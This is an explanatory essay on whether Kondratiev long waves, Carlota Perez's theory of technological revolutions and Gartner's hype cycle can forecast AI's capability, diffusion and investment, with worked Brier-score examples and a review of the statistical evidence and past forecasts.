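# Hype cycles, long waves and technological revolutions as tools for forecasting AI

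## What do these models claim, and what would make them useful forecasts?

Many writers on technology hold that new inventions follow a recurring pattern in which excitement and investment build up, disappointment or a crash follows, and wide use comes later. Three families of model make this idea more specific. Nikolai Kondratiev, a Soviet economist, described waves of about 50 years in prices and output. Carlota Perez, who studies technology and economic development, describes a series of technological revolutions, each of which takes 50 to 60 years to work through an economy. The research and advisory firm Gartner draws a "hype cycle", a curve showing how expectations about a technology rise, collapse and partly recover. People have used all three to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop.

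On January 15, 2026, Gartner (2026) placed AI in the "Trough of Disillusionment", the part of its curve where interest falls because early uses disappoint. John-David Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, said AI would stay there throughout 2026. He therefore expected companies to get AI mostly from their existing software suppliers, and not to scale it up until they could better predict the returns. In the same announcement, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI would grow 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. The two forecasts are compatible because they mostly concern different companies. Technology companies building AI infrastructure accounted for $401 billion of the expected increase, more than half of it, while the disappointment was among the ordinary companies that were supposed to use what the technology companies built.

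### The three families

In 1925 Kondratiev published a study of prices, interest rates and output in Britain, France and the United States, in which he found swings of roughly 50 years (writers usually allow 40 to 60). Natale Labia (2026), in *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, retells this history to argue that the AI boom is near its end. Labia, the chief economist of an investment firm, describes each swing as running from expansion to mania, then through crisis and depression and back to boom. Labia lists record borrowing, soaring valuations and rising interest rates as signs that AI investment has reached a late stage of mania. But Kondratiev waves describe prices and output across whole economies. The original series don't track any particular technology, and economists still dispute whether the waves exist.

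Perez builds on Kondratiev but focuses more on finance and institutions than on price series. In *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, the outline of her current book project, she counts five revolutions since the 1770s: mechanised manufacturing and canals; steam and railways; steel and heavy engineering; oil and the car; and, from the early 1970s, information technology. She treats AI as a third boost to the information technology revolution, after microelectronics and the internet, rather than as a sixth revolution. Each revolution drives what she calls a great surge of development, lasting 50 to 60 years. Financiers lead the first half, called installation, which ends in one or more crashes. A turning point follows, when governments may reform their institutions to suit the new technology. If they do, a golden age begins and the benefits spread more widely. Perez concedes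 that the present surge has lasted much longer than the earlier ones.

Gartner's curve is on a smaller scale, since it follows one technology at a time. Its vertical axis measures expectations, according to Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Deep Technologies, 2024* (2024). The curve has five phases: a breakthrough sets off publicity (the trigger), a few success stories push expectations too high (the peak), experiments fail to deliver (the trough), companies gradually work out what the technology is good for (the slope), and mainstream adoption takes off (the plateau). Analysts place technologies on the curve by consensus, and in the early phases they rely more on the amount of hype than on the technology's maturity, according to Gartner's own guide to the method, Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003). The guide estimated that the fastest technologies take two to four years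 to move through the curve, normal ones five to eight years, and slow ones, including email, the internet and AI, one or two decades. Gartner now gives three to five years as a common figure.

### Capability, diffusion and investment

People who ask where AI is going usually want to know about one of three things other than prices, institutions and expectations, and they often switch between the three without noticing.

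A capability forecast gives the date when an AI system will first be able to do a particular task, such as running a company's accounts without help. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect, usually start from a forecast of this kind.

Diffusion is how far and how fast a technology spreads once it works, including how heavily people use it. For AI, it matters a lot who is adopting it. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a column that first ran in the Financial Times, reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. It also cited a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 95% of companies were getting no return from generative AI. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) found that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, which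 are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. These findings can all be true at once, so anyone who forecasts "slow adoption" has to say which of them the forecast is about.

The usual question about investment in building AI is whether there will be a crash. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centres would need a cumulative $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. This is a forecast about the owners' finances, and a data centre can lose its owner a lot of money while the models running in it improve every month.

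None of the three cycle models measures capability directly. In 2003, Linden and Fenn drew separate curves for a technology's performance, adoption and hype, and noted that hype normally peaks when there is almost no adoption and the products are poor. They also noted exceptions such as text messaging, where performance and adoption took off before the hype peaked or at the same time. A technology's position on the hype curve therefore doesn't establish its position on the other two. Concluding that AI progress will slow because expectations have fallen requires a further argument, perhaps that disappointed investors will cut research budgets, and evidence for that argument.

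Gartner's trough forecast was a better guide to companies' caution about AI than to spending on it. Suppose an investor read it in January 2026 and concluded that companies would be cautious with AI and that spending on it would therefore stall. The prediction of caution held up reasonably well. In May, Gartner (2026) still found "limited appetite" among organisations for using AI to make disruptive changes, and a preference for small gains in efficiency. The October figure for agents also suggests caution. The prediction of a stall was badly wrong. Gartner raised its estimate of spending growth in 2026 from 44% to 47% in May, and then to 49.5% in September, for a total of $2.7 trillion, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. These are estimates for a year that had not ended, and they come from the same firm that made the trough forecast,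 so they aren't an independent check, but both revisions were upward. Neither of the investor's predictions was about capability. By October, Gartner said that worries about generative AI had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and paid for themselves.

### What a forecast needs

A cycle model is useful for forecasting if people can use it to make dated, falsifiable statements before the event. Over a series of such statements, they must also do better than someone who follows a simple rule.

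Much of what people say about AI using cycle models doesn't meet these standards, even though they sound easy to meet. One problem is timing. Perez told the Financial Times columnist, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." This may well be a fair reading of the history, but as a forecast it would fit a crash in 2027 as well as one in 2037, and an investor would need to act very differently in the two cases. The outline of Perez's book project even lists, as a research question, whether the information technology revolution is at its turning point, already in deployment (the second half of a surge) or close to exhaustion. Without an answer, it is hard to date whatever comes next.

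The hype cycle does less well on the second condition. Gartner gives rough dates, but Linden and Fenn also allowed for "fast-track" technologies that skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies that cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment (AI was one of their examples), "ghosts" that stay in the trough for years, and technologies that go "extinct" before reaching the plateau. Together, these cover nearly everything a technology could do, so a label is a forecast only if the analyst picks it before the outcome is known.

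A forecast's wording also affects whether it can be tested. Gartner's October calculation about data centres came with the claim that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending "could be exposed to impairment" (a write-down in the value of an asset) by the end of 2030 if providers keep spending at the current pace. It is hard to think of anything that could happen by 2030 to show this is false. By contrast, the firm expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. That forecast has a date and a number, so counting the cancellations could show it to be wrong.

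Even then, a correct forecast may not be worth much if a simple rule gives almost the same answer. In November 2026 Gartner forecast that AI spending would reach $4 trillion in 2027, 47.5% more than in 2026. Someone who took September's estimate of $2.7 trillion for 2026 and assumed that the year's 49.5% growth would repeat would get $4.04 trillion. So if spending does reach $4 trillion, Gartner will have shown little more than the ability to assume that next year will resemble this one. Forecasters call such a rule a baseline, and they measure a method's skill by how much it reduces error compared with the baseline.

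### Reference classes and base rates

For yes-or-no questions, the natural baseline is the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to count are called the reference class.

William Gildea, for example, studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 investment booms that needed a physical buildout, including British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. If AI belongs in this group, a forecaster who knew nothing else about it should start from a 75% chance of a bust.

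It is harder to say whether AI belongs in that class. Warren and Gildea point out that, as in past busts, investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. But the builders in past busts got ahead of their paying customers, and so far AI companies have not. By their estimate, AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service, although it would have to grow 64% a year to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years. A class limited to booms with paying customers might have a much lower base rate than 75%, but it would contain fewer cases, and Warren and Gildea don't give a figure for one. Historians may also be more likely to notice a boom, and to call it one, if it ended badly, which could bias any class of this kind. And this base rate covers only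 investment, so it doesn't help forecast when AI will be able to do something or how many people will use it.

### Scoring a run of forecasts

The usual way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions:

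Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The skill score then compares a method with the baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (method's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they were worse.

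In an invented example, five investment booms are under way, and three forecasters estimate the probability that each will end in a bust. The first uses Gildea's base rate of 75% every time. The second believes in cycles and says 95% every time. The third looks at each boom and tries to tell them apart. Four of the five then go bust.

| Boom | Went bust? | Base rate | Cycle believer | Case by case |
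|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | Yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C | Yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| D | No | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| E | Yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.1625 | 0.1825 | 0.062 |
| **Skill score** | | 0 | −0.12 | 0.62 |

The believer made four errors of 0.05, which square to 0.0025 each, and one of 0.95, which squares to 0.9025. The squares add up to 0.9125, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.1825. The believer called four of the five booms correctly but still did worse than the base rate, because the one miss was so confident. The third forecaster gains mostly on boom D, by seeing that it was different. The base rate already reflects the fact that booms usually end in busts, so to be useful, a cycle model would have to help forecasters tell which booms won't, as the third forecaster did with boom D, or when the others will.

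Five questions are also far too few to judge a method. If boom D had gone bust too, the believer's skill score would have jumped from −0.12, which is useless, to 0.96, which is nearly perfect. This problem is serious for the two longer models, because Perez identifies only five revolutions, the last unfinished, and 250 years of economic history contain at most about five Kondratiev waves.

### Hindcasts and patterns found afterwards

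Waiting 50 years to score a forecast is impractical, but researchers can test a method with a hindcast, which means running it only on data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. To hindcast the hype cycle, for example, a researcher could take one of Gartner's old charts, note when it predicted each technology would reach the plateau, and count how many did so on time. The researcher has to use the charts as Gartner originally published them, because later ones leave out technologies that analysts have since dropped, which makes the pattern look better than it was.

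This is a much harder test than finding that the pattern fits past events. Someone who already knows what happened can choose the starting date, data series and exceptions to make a good fit easier to get. With long waves, for example, suppose someone fixes one peak and lets every wave last 40 to 60 years. The second peak after it could fall between years 80 and 120, the third between 120 and 180, and the fourth between 160 and 240. A crisis in any year from 80 onward would therefore fall within the allowed range for some peak. Marking each peak as it arrives would narrow the range, but the next peak would still have a 20-year window, which is not much use for forecasting AI over the next five years.

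A hindcast doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the person running it usually knows the history and may unintentionally design rules that fit it. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the rules on one set of cases and testing them on another. Forecasts published in advance, with dates, are better evidence where they exist.

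## Do Kondratiev waves exist, and did forecasts based on them come true?

Prices in Britain, France and the United States rose and fell in long swings between the 1780s and the 1920s, and most later tests agree with Kondratiev that these swings lasted about 50 years. His larger claim, that whole economies swing in this way, has much weaker support. Forecasts based on the waves have a poor record, at least where they were specific enough to check.

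### How Kondratiev found the waves

Kondratiev collected 25 series on prices, wages, interest rates, foreign trade and the production of goods such as coal, iron and lead. In *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, Hecht (2023) used the original tables to rerun the four-step calculations for 16 of them.

1. Fit a smooth curve to the series to represent its long-run trend. For English commodity prices from 1780 to 1914, Kondratiev used 139 − 1.113t − 0.0028t² + 0.0002t³, where t is time in years.
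2. Subtract the curve from the actual figures. The remainder, called the residual, is how far prices stood above or below the trend in each year.
3. Replace each residual with the average of the nine years centred on it. Ordinary business cycles last roughly nine years, so this flattens them.
4. Find the peaks and troughs of the smoothed line and measure the distance between them.

Kondratiev didn't follow the fourth step. His published table dates the turning points by the highest and lowest values of the raw series, which can be many years from those of the smoothed line. Hecht found that the smoothed line for English prices peaks in 1803 and reaches its next trough in 1830, while Kondratiev's table gives 1814 and 1849.

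The swings are also less even than "about 50 years" suggests. On the smoothed line, the peaks in English prices are 70 and then 47 years apart, and the troughs are 42 and then 65 years apart. The average gap is 58.5 years for peaks and 53.5 for troughs, but each average comes from only two gaps, which differ by 23 years.

Hecht also fitted a more modern model, which estimates the trend and the cycles together instead of removing the trend first. The estimated long cycles averaged 49.3 years and ranged from 39 years for English iron to 61 for French prices. Hecht takes this as confirmation of Kondratiev, but it is weaker than it looks, because the French price series runs only from 1858 to 1925 and so covers little more than one 61-year cycle. The model also fits a short, an intermediate and a long cycle to every series, so its estimate of the long cycle's length doesn't show whether such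 a cycle exists.

### How smoothing can make a wave

Eugen Slutsky, a statistician who worked under Kondratiev in Moscow, showed in 1927 that a moving average of random numbers can rise and fall in regular-looking cycles. The British statistician Udny Yule published related work at about the same time, so economists call this the Slutsky-Yule effect.

It happens because averaging shrinks short swings much more than long ones. A nine-year average multiplies the height of a swing that takes P years by

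sin(9π/P) ÷ (9 × sin(π/P))

Ignoring the sign, this gives:

| Length of swing | Height left after nine-year averaging |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 95% |
| 30 years | 86% |
| 20 years | 70% |
| 10 years | 11% |
| 9 years | 0% |
| 5 years | 11% |

In a series of random yearly numbers, swings longer than 20 years account for only 10% of the variance. After nine-year averaging, they account for about 73%, because the averaging removes nearly all of the shorter swings.

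Smoothing alone doesn't turn random numbers into a 50-year wave. The smoothed numbers cross their average every six or seven years, so a full swing takes about 13. But economic series aren't purely random from year to year. Most of a rise in prices lasts into the following year, so slow swings are larger than fast ones even before smoothing. Smoothing then flattens the fast swings, and subtracting a trend curve removes the slowest. Kondratiev's waves are among the swings that remain.

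Silverberg (2003) points out in *Long Waves*, a review of the field, that without a good reason for choosing a particular trend curve, a researcher can produce almost any long cycle by using a more complicated formula. Critics raised this objection against Kondratiev as early as 1942. Rainer Metz, a German economic historian, later repeated the procedure on one of Kondratiev's series and found a 37-year cycle.

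*Spurious Periodicities in Cliometric Series* (Kufenko, 2016) shows how easily removing the trend from economic data can produce misleading cycles. It tested output records for six countries from 1820 to 2010, removing the trend first with a filter that kept only cycles shorter than 25 years, and then by using year-to-year changes. Filters tend to exaggerate long cycles and year-to-year changes tend to exaggerate short ones, so a cycle that stands out from random noise with both methods is more likely to be real. After filtering, all six countries had a significant cycle of between 15 and 24 years, but none of these cycles was significant in the year-to-year changes. The filter excluded 50-year waves, so this isn't evidence against them. But a record of 191 years contains about eight cycles of 24 years and fewer than four of 50, so researchers should be even more careful when they look for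 50-year waves.

Kondratiev's method would probably have found long waves even if there were none, though this does not prove that his waves did not exist.

### Four cycles are very few

Researchers have since turned to spectral analysis, which splits a series into sine waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for. It can separate only waves that fit into the record a whole number of times. In a 200-year record, these last 200, 100, 67, 50, 40 and 33 years, and so on. Because none falls between 50 and 67, the test can't properly tell a 52-year cycle from a 60-year one. Only two of these lengths, 40 and 50 years, fall within the Kondratiev range of 40 to 60 years. Software can draw a smooth line between them, but that adds no information.

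*A Wavelet Investigation of Periodic Long Swings in the Economy* (Focacci, 2023) lists three recommendations from the statistical literature for how many repetitions are enough to establish a cycle: at least three, seven, or ten. Even three requires at least 150 years of data, which researchers have for a few countries. Seven 50-year cycles starting in 1780 would not be complete until 2130.

### Prices pass the tests, output mostly doesn't

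An early test, *A Spectral Analysis of the Kondratieff-Cycle* (van Ewijk, 1982), used price and production series from Britain, France, Germany and the United States. It found evidence for a long cycle in prices but against one in production.

Focacci reached much the same result 40 years later by using a different technique, wavelet analysis, on Kondratiev's own data. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation. By sliding it along a series and stretching it, a researcher can see which cycle lengths are strong in which decades, so the method works even if cycles don't run regularly through the whole record. The strongest cycle lasted between 32 and 64 years in five of the 12 series, three of commodity prices and two of bond prices. For wages, trade, coal, iron and lead, it was longer than 128 years. Focacci then tested output per head in ten countries, using records that go back to 1252 for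 Britain, and the 32-to-64-year band was never the strongest.

Focacci's finding of a long wave in prices, and the failure to find one in output, may both be less solid than they look. Focacci checked the cycles against purely random numbers, which is an easy benchmark for prices to beat because they change slowly. Focacci argued that wavelets don't require the researcher to remove the trend first. But output per head has grown enormously, and such growth appears in a wavelet test as a very long cycle, which could hide a smaller one of 50 years. For eight of the ten countries, the strongest cycle was longer than 128 years.

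The best case for a wave in output is Korotayev and Tsirel's *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (2010), which reported a cycle of 52 to 53 years in the yearly growth of world gross domestic product (GDP) from 1871 to 2007. In the raw figures, this cycle accounted for about 5% of the variation and was statistically insignificant. The strongest cycle lasted 13 to 15 years, and they attributed it to the spacing of the two world wars and the Great Depression. Replacing only the war years with average growth didn't help. When they replaced every year from 1914 to 1946, the probability that noise would produce so strong a 50-year cycle fell to 6–7%. They also found a 17-year cycle, which fits into the long one almost exactly three times. Counting the two as a single wave lowered the probability to 4–5%, just under the usual 5% threshold.

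This result is fragile. The researchers tried four versions of the data and then merged two cycles, and the 4–5% probability for the version that worked isn't adjusted for the versions that didn't. They also replaced 33 years of data, which leaves only 104 years of real data, exactly two waves of 52 years.

Replacing those years also conflicts with Kondratiev's argument that the waves came from inside the capitalist economy and helped to bring on wars. A researcher who removes the wars as outside interference gives up that part of the argument. Gallegati, who believes in long waves, objects to the same practice in *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* and borrows a description of it as "studying history by erasing part of the history".

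Korotayev and Tsirel also offered evidence that doesn't depend on spectral analysis. They compared average growth in the rising and falling phases that long-wave writers had marked out, and found that after 1870 growth was always faster in the rising phases than in the falling phases next to them. World output grew 2.57% a year in 1895–1913 (rising), 1.50% in 1914–46 (falling), 4.84% in 1947–73 (rising), 3.05% in 1974–91 (falling) and 3.49% in 1992–2007 (rising). But the writers who drew those boundaries already knew when growth had been fast or slow, so the match is a weak test of whether the waves exist.

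Before 1870 the pattern reverses. World output grew 1.26% a year in 1851–75, supposedly a rising phase, and 1.68% in 1876–94, supposedly a falling one. Korotayev and Tsirel attribute this to China, then a far larger economy than Britain's, where the Taiping Rebellion and the famines around it cut output by more than a fifth between 1850 and 1870. In Western countries alone, growth slowed from 2.45% to 2.16%, as the theory predicts. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the world wave appears only after 1870, and only if researchers exclude the disasters of 1914 to 1946.

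Korotayev and Tsirel concede that the wave in price indices disappears after the Second World War. The best-supported wave is therefore one in prices that ended some 80 years ago, and it is hard to see how that could help anyone date a boom in data centres.

### What defenders say, and what it costs them

Defenders of long waves have a good reply to the spectral tests. Gallegati points out that these tests look for cycles of fixed length, while real economic cycles vary. *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France* goes further, arguing that a cycle need not be regular, so spectral analysis can neither prove nor refute one. Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who did most to popularise Kondratiev, wrote in 1939 that nothing in his own model pointed to a constant period. Perez doesn't insist on a strict period either.

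Gallegati applied wavelets to wholesale prices in France, Britain and the United States from 1791 to 2012. The resulting long waves had dates similar to those in the earlier literature, and included waves after 1945 that are invisible in the raw figures because prices mostly rose. However, the technique splits every series into bands by cycle length, one of which covers 32 to 64 years, and any slow-moving series will show some movement in that band. The average wave length Gallegati gives, 48 years, is just the midpoint of the band.

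There is better evidence for some regularity in infrastructure. Silverberg reports that the S-curves researchers fitted to the spread of successive transport and energy systems came about 50 years apart, with surprising regularity. Other technologies spread faster and are less evenly spaced. Nobody has explained the 50-year spacing in infrastructure, and the number of systems is small.

Even if the waves are real but irregular, as their defenders argue, a forecaster can't use them to date the next turn precisely. The table of phases that Korotayev and Tsirel compiled gives each turning point as a range of years, because writers disagree about it. Taken at their widest, these ranges mean that past falling phases lasted anywhere from 10 to 41 years. The table puts the start of the latest falling phase at 2008–10, with a question mark, so the next rise could begin at any time from 2018 to 2051.

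Silverberg suggests abandoning the idea of a 50-year cycle. Economic series seem to contain fluctuations of every length, with the slower ones larger, and no length stands out. In that case, people see waves of about 50 years partly because the records are too short to show longer ones. Silverberg and Lehnert also built a simulated economy in which innovations arrived at random but at a steady average rate, and firms invested more in the more profitable technologies. Output went through large swings lasting 40 to 60 years, but not on a regular schedule. This suggests that an economy can have long booms and slumps without a regular cycle that could be used to forecast the next one.

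### Do big innovations arrive in clusters?

Many long-wave theories attribute the 50-year cycle to bursts of basic innovations, meaning inventions that create new industries. Gerhard Mensch, a German economist, argued in 1975 that these bursts come during depressions, because firms have less to lose when profits collapse. In good times they can keep making money from existing products, so they ignore risky new ideas.

 

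Anyone who tests this idea has to decide which inventions count as basic innovations and when each one began. In 1981 and 1982, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticised Mensch for relying on a list whose compilers had never meant it to be representative, and which dealt more with inventions than with products on sale. According to *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005), the three found much weaker clustering than Mensch had, mostly at the start of the upswing. They also argued that the date of an innovation matters less than when it spreads, which may be many years later.

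Innovations can also look clustered when they are not. If they arrive independently at an average of one a year, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. About 37 years in a century will then have no innovations, and about eight will have three or more, so a chart of the counts would look clumpy. The variance of Poisson counts equals their mean, and real clustering pushes the variance higher.

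Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) used this property in *Breaking the Waves*. They merged two earlier lists of basic innovations, counted each innovation once, and allowed for the fact that innovations have become more frequent over time. The variance was still higher than the mean, so there was some real clustering. This was the weakest of the clustering hypotheses they tested, and the only one the data supported. They found no regular interval between clusters, and a busy period didn't make the next one any busier, so these clusters are no use for forecasting.

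De Groot and Franses disagree, using the same merged list, which covers 1764 to 1976. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years, kept the five that fitted best (5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years) and concluded that innovations do move in cycles. With 66 candidates, some were likely to fit well by luck, and even so, the 13-year and 34-year cycles weren't statistically significant. The relationship between innovations and Kondratiev's waves also reversed over time. From 1750 to 1850 innovations were scarce when the economic wave was low, as if slumps held them back. From 1883 to 1970 they were plentiful when the wave was low, as Mensch would expect. De Groot and Franses say they can't tell which pattern will prevail, so their model gives no reason to expect either a rise or a fall in innovation in the next slump.

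### The forecasts

Mensch forecast that about two-thirds of the basic innovations of the second half of the twentieth century would come in the decade around 1989. That would require twice as many basic innovations in those ten years as in the other 40. The decade did produce the World Wide Web, digital mobile phones and the lithium-ion battery. But the other 40 years produced the integrated circuit, the laser, the communications satellite, the contraceptive pill and the microprocessor, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong. A defender could still dispute this, because there is no agreed list of basic innovations.

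Long-wave researchers often cite the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti's work on energy and transport, and his forecasts are easier to check. In 1979 he and Nebojsa Nakicenovic fitted S-curves to each fuel's share of the world's energy and extended them far into the twenty-first century. They forecast that coal would decline steadily and natural gas would become the leading fuel. In the early 2020s oil was still the leading fuel, and coal supplied about a quarter of the world's primary energy, more than gas did.

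Ravi Batra, an Indian-American economist, predicted a depression in the bestseller *The Great Depression of 1990*. Batra's theory was related to Kondratiev's but used cycles of 30 and 60 years in money, inflation and regulation. The depression did not happen. A recession began in the United States in July 1990, but it lasted eight months and was followed by a ten-year expansion, the longest on record at that time. Matching the year of a recession is weak evidence for the theory. Eight American recessions began in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, so a year chosen at random had nearly a one-in-five chance of matching one.

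The most successful forecast was of the 2008 crisis. Korotayev and Tsirel say that Lynch in 2004 and Pantin and Lapkin in 2006 forecast that the upswing would end in 2008–10. The rising phases in the table lasted between 17 and 35 years, so one that began between 1984 and 1991 could have ended at any time from 2001 to 2026. If a single crisis was equally likely in each of those 26 years, a three-year window had about a 12% chance of including it by luck, so the forecasts deserve some credit. But the table names only the writers whose dates matched, and we can't tell how surprising two correct forecasts are without knowing about the others. These writers also forecast the start of a long slow phase, which is a larger claim, and it is much less clear that it came true.

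In 2010, Korotayev and Tsirel gave two possible readings of the crisis. It was either the start of the slow phase or a dip between two peaks, with a new upswing starting in 2011–12 and reaching its maximum in 2018–20. They said it wasn't yet possible to choose between them, and warned that small changes in the data could shift the dates of the second reading. Because one reading predicted slower growth and the other faster growth, almost any outcome would have matched one of them.

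Taken separately, neither forecast did well. By World Bank figures, the world economy grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s, roughly the same pace as in 1992–2007. It did not climb to a peak in 2018–20. Growth slowed in 2019, and output shrank by about 3% in 2020, when the pandemic struck. The pandemic can fairly be called an outside shock, but the upswing hadn't appeared before it. The forecast of a slow phase fits better if the phase starts in 2008 than if it starts in 2010, because the earlier start includes the crisis years, which lower the average growth rate. Both dates are within the range in the table.

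They also wrote that the age of information technology had nearly exhausted its capacity for fast growth, which was a reasonable view in 2010. Sixteen years later, Gartner expects the world to spend $2.7 trillion on AI in one year, and Perez counts AI as part of the same information technology revolution.

Forecasters disagree about whether a sixth wave has started. In January 2010 the fund manager Allianz Global Investors published a report, *The Sixth Kondratieff*, that dated the new wave from about 2010, when Korotayev and Tsirel thought the fifth might be starting its downswing. Korotayev and Tsirel report that other writers expected nanotechnology and biotechnology to lead the sixth wave, and Allianz had a similar list that included environmental technology and health care. AI, which has since attracted far more investment than nanotechnology, was not expected to lead it.

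Someone who wants to use long waves to forecast AI therefore has to choose a chronology first. Labia puts the AI boom in the late mania that comes before a crisis. By Allianz's dates, 2026 is 16 years into a new wave, and past upswings lasted longer than that. By the dates in Korotayev and Tsirel's table, the economy could still be in the fifth wave's slow phase, or the sixth could already have begun. These chronologies imply, respectively, a crash, several more good years, and nothing definite, and the historical data don't favour any of them.

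## Does Perez's theory of technological revolutions predict what AI will do?

Perez kept Kondratiev's idea that capitalism develops in long swings, but she defined the swings by how societies absorb new technologies rather than by growth statistics. Her explanation of why a financial crash tends to come before broad prosperity is more convincing than the case for a 50-year wave in output. But it is much less useful for forecasting AI, because it doesn't specify when the crash or the prosperity will come, and people who accept it disagree about which stage AI has reached.

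### How a surge works

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Perez divided each great surge into four phases. Irruption and frenzy make up the installation period, and synergy and maturity make up the deployment period. The turning point comes between the two periods.

Perez told Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, that a new surge begins when the industries of the previous technological revolution mature at roughly the same time. Productivity growth slows, markets fill up and profits fall, so investors look for something new. A striking invention, which she calls a "big bang", then draws their attention to new opportunities. For information technology, it was Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

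Financiers lead the irruption phase because established companies are badly placed to do it. Perez (2012) argues in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* that the managers of these companies have to unlearn the habits that made them successful with older technology. Someone also has to fund a lot of experiments, because nobody knows yet which uses of the new technology will be profitable. Perez thinks governments mostly need to stay out of the way at this stage.

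Early successes attract more money, which starts the frenzy, and share prices stop tracking profits. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, quotes a passage from Perez's 2002 book that gives another reason a frenzy can't last. Rising inequality gives more money to people who invest it, but leaves too few ordinary customers for companies to produce at full scale. When the bubble bursts, the investors lose their money, but the canals, railways or cables they paid for remain.

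The crash and the recession after it form the turning point. Growing public anger puts governments under pressure to regulate finance and increase demand. If they do, the lead passes to production capital, Perez's term for companies that profit by producing things and can wait for returns. This begins the synergy phase, or golden age. Her favourite example is the United States after the Second World War, where government policy favoured suburban house building and the welfare state helped workers buy the houses. People who moved to the suburbs needed cars and household appliances, so manufacturers had growing markets for decades. In the maturity phase, markets become saturated again, and investors with idle money start looking for the next revolution.

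The synergy phase isn't always benign. In the book, Perez described the war economy of Nazi Germany as "a synergy phase of a sort", since it also put mass production to full use.

### Dating the five surges

Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, gave the dates below. The lengths, in years, come from subtracting one date from another.

| Revolution | Big bang | Turning point | Installation | Turning point lasted | Deployment |
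|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's mill | 1793–97 | 22 | 4 | 32 |
| Steam and railways | 1829, the *Rocket* locomotive | 1848–50 | 19 | 2 | 25 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steel plant | 1890–95 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, Ford's Model T | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | 21 | 4 or 14 | 38 or 28 |
| Information technology | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | 2000–03 and 2008–? | 29 or 37 | unfinished | – |

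Installation lasted 15 to 22 years in the four completed surges, and 19 on average. For information technology it took 29 years if the dot-com crash ended it, and 37 if the 2008 crisis did. Deployment varied even more, from 13 years for steel to 38 for mass production in Europe. Successive big bangs were 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart.

Perez acknowledged this in 2015, when she wrote that the dating was "inevitably fuzzy" and that the regularities lay "more in the type of process than in the dates or durations". She describes a recurring sequence, and anyone who uses it as a timetable goes further than she does. But a sequence without dates gives a forecaster of AI little to work with, so it is still useful to check how well it would have worked as a timetable.

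A researcher in 1985 who accepted the first four rows of the table and knew that the microprocessor had started a new surge would have predicted a crash between 1986 and 1993, based on the lengths of the earlier installation periods. In October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20% in one day, and the researcher would probably have concluded that the turning point had come. But no long recession followed, and the internet boom hadn't begun. The same method works better for mass production, where the first three installation periods put the crash between 1923 and 1930, and it came in 1929. But both tests give the researcher start dates that Perez chose with hindsight.

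Those start dates are partly a matter of judgment. Perez describes the big bang as an innovation impressive enough to reveal "a whole universe of creativity" and profit, which is easier to recognise once historians know what it led to. Her dates also vary. The table starts mass production with the Model T in 1908, but Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, starts it with Ford's assembly line in 1913, which would cut its installation period from 21 years to 16. The steel surge had several crashes, mostly in countries such as Argentina and Australia. Dating its turning point from the American panic of 1893 would make its installation period 18 years instead of 15.

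The golden ages are also hard to date. In the 2025 interview, Perez dated the Belle Époque, the golden age of steel, from 1871 to 1914. These are the usual dates for the period in France, but they would make the golden age begin four years before the revolution that, in her theory, caused it.

### Could anything count against the theory?

In an early, largely enthusiastic review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Roehner (2003) warned that Perez had only five observations, so a mechanism with more than five adjustable parts would have more parts than observations. Roehner suggested that she add numbers to her mostly qualitative account and get more cases by including revolutions in single industries, such as nylon and jet airliners.

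Perez explained in a 2015 paper that she moved away from long waves because the growth figures didn't fit. The older chronology placed the 1920s in a downswing, although the United States boomed that decade and companies were already spreading the technologies behind the post-war boom. She therefore studied how far each set of technologies had spread, rather than output figures. She wrote that long waves can be tested statistically, while great surges are "a historical narrative".

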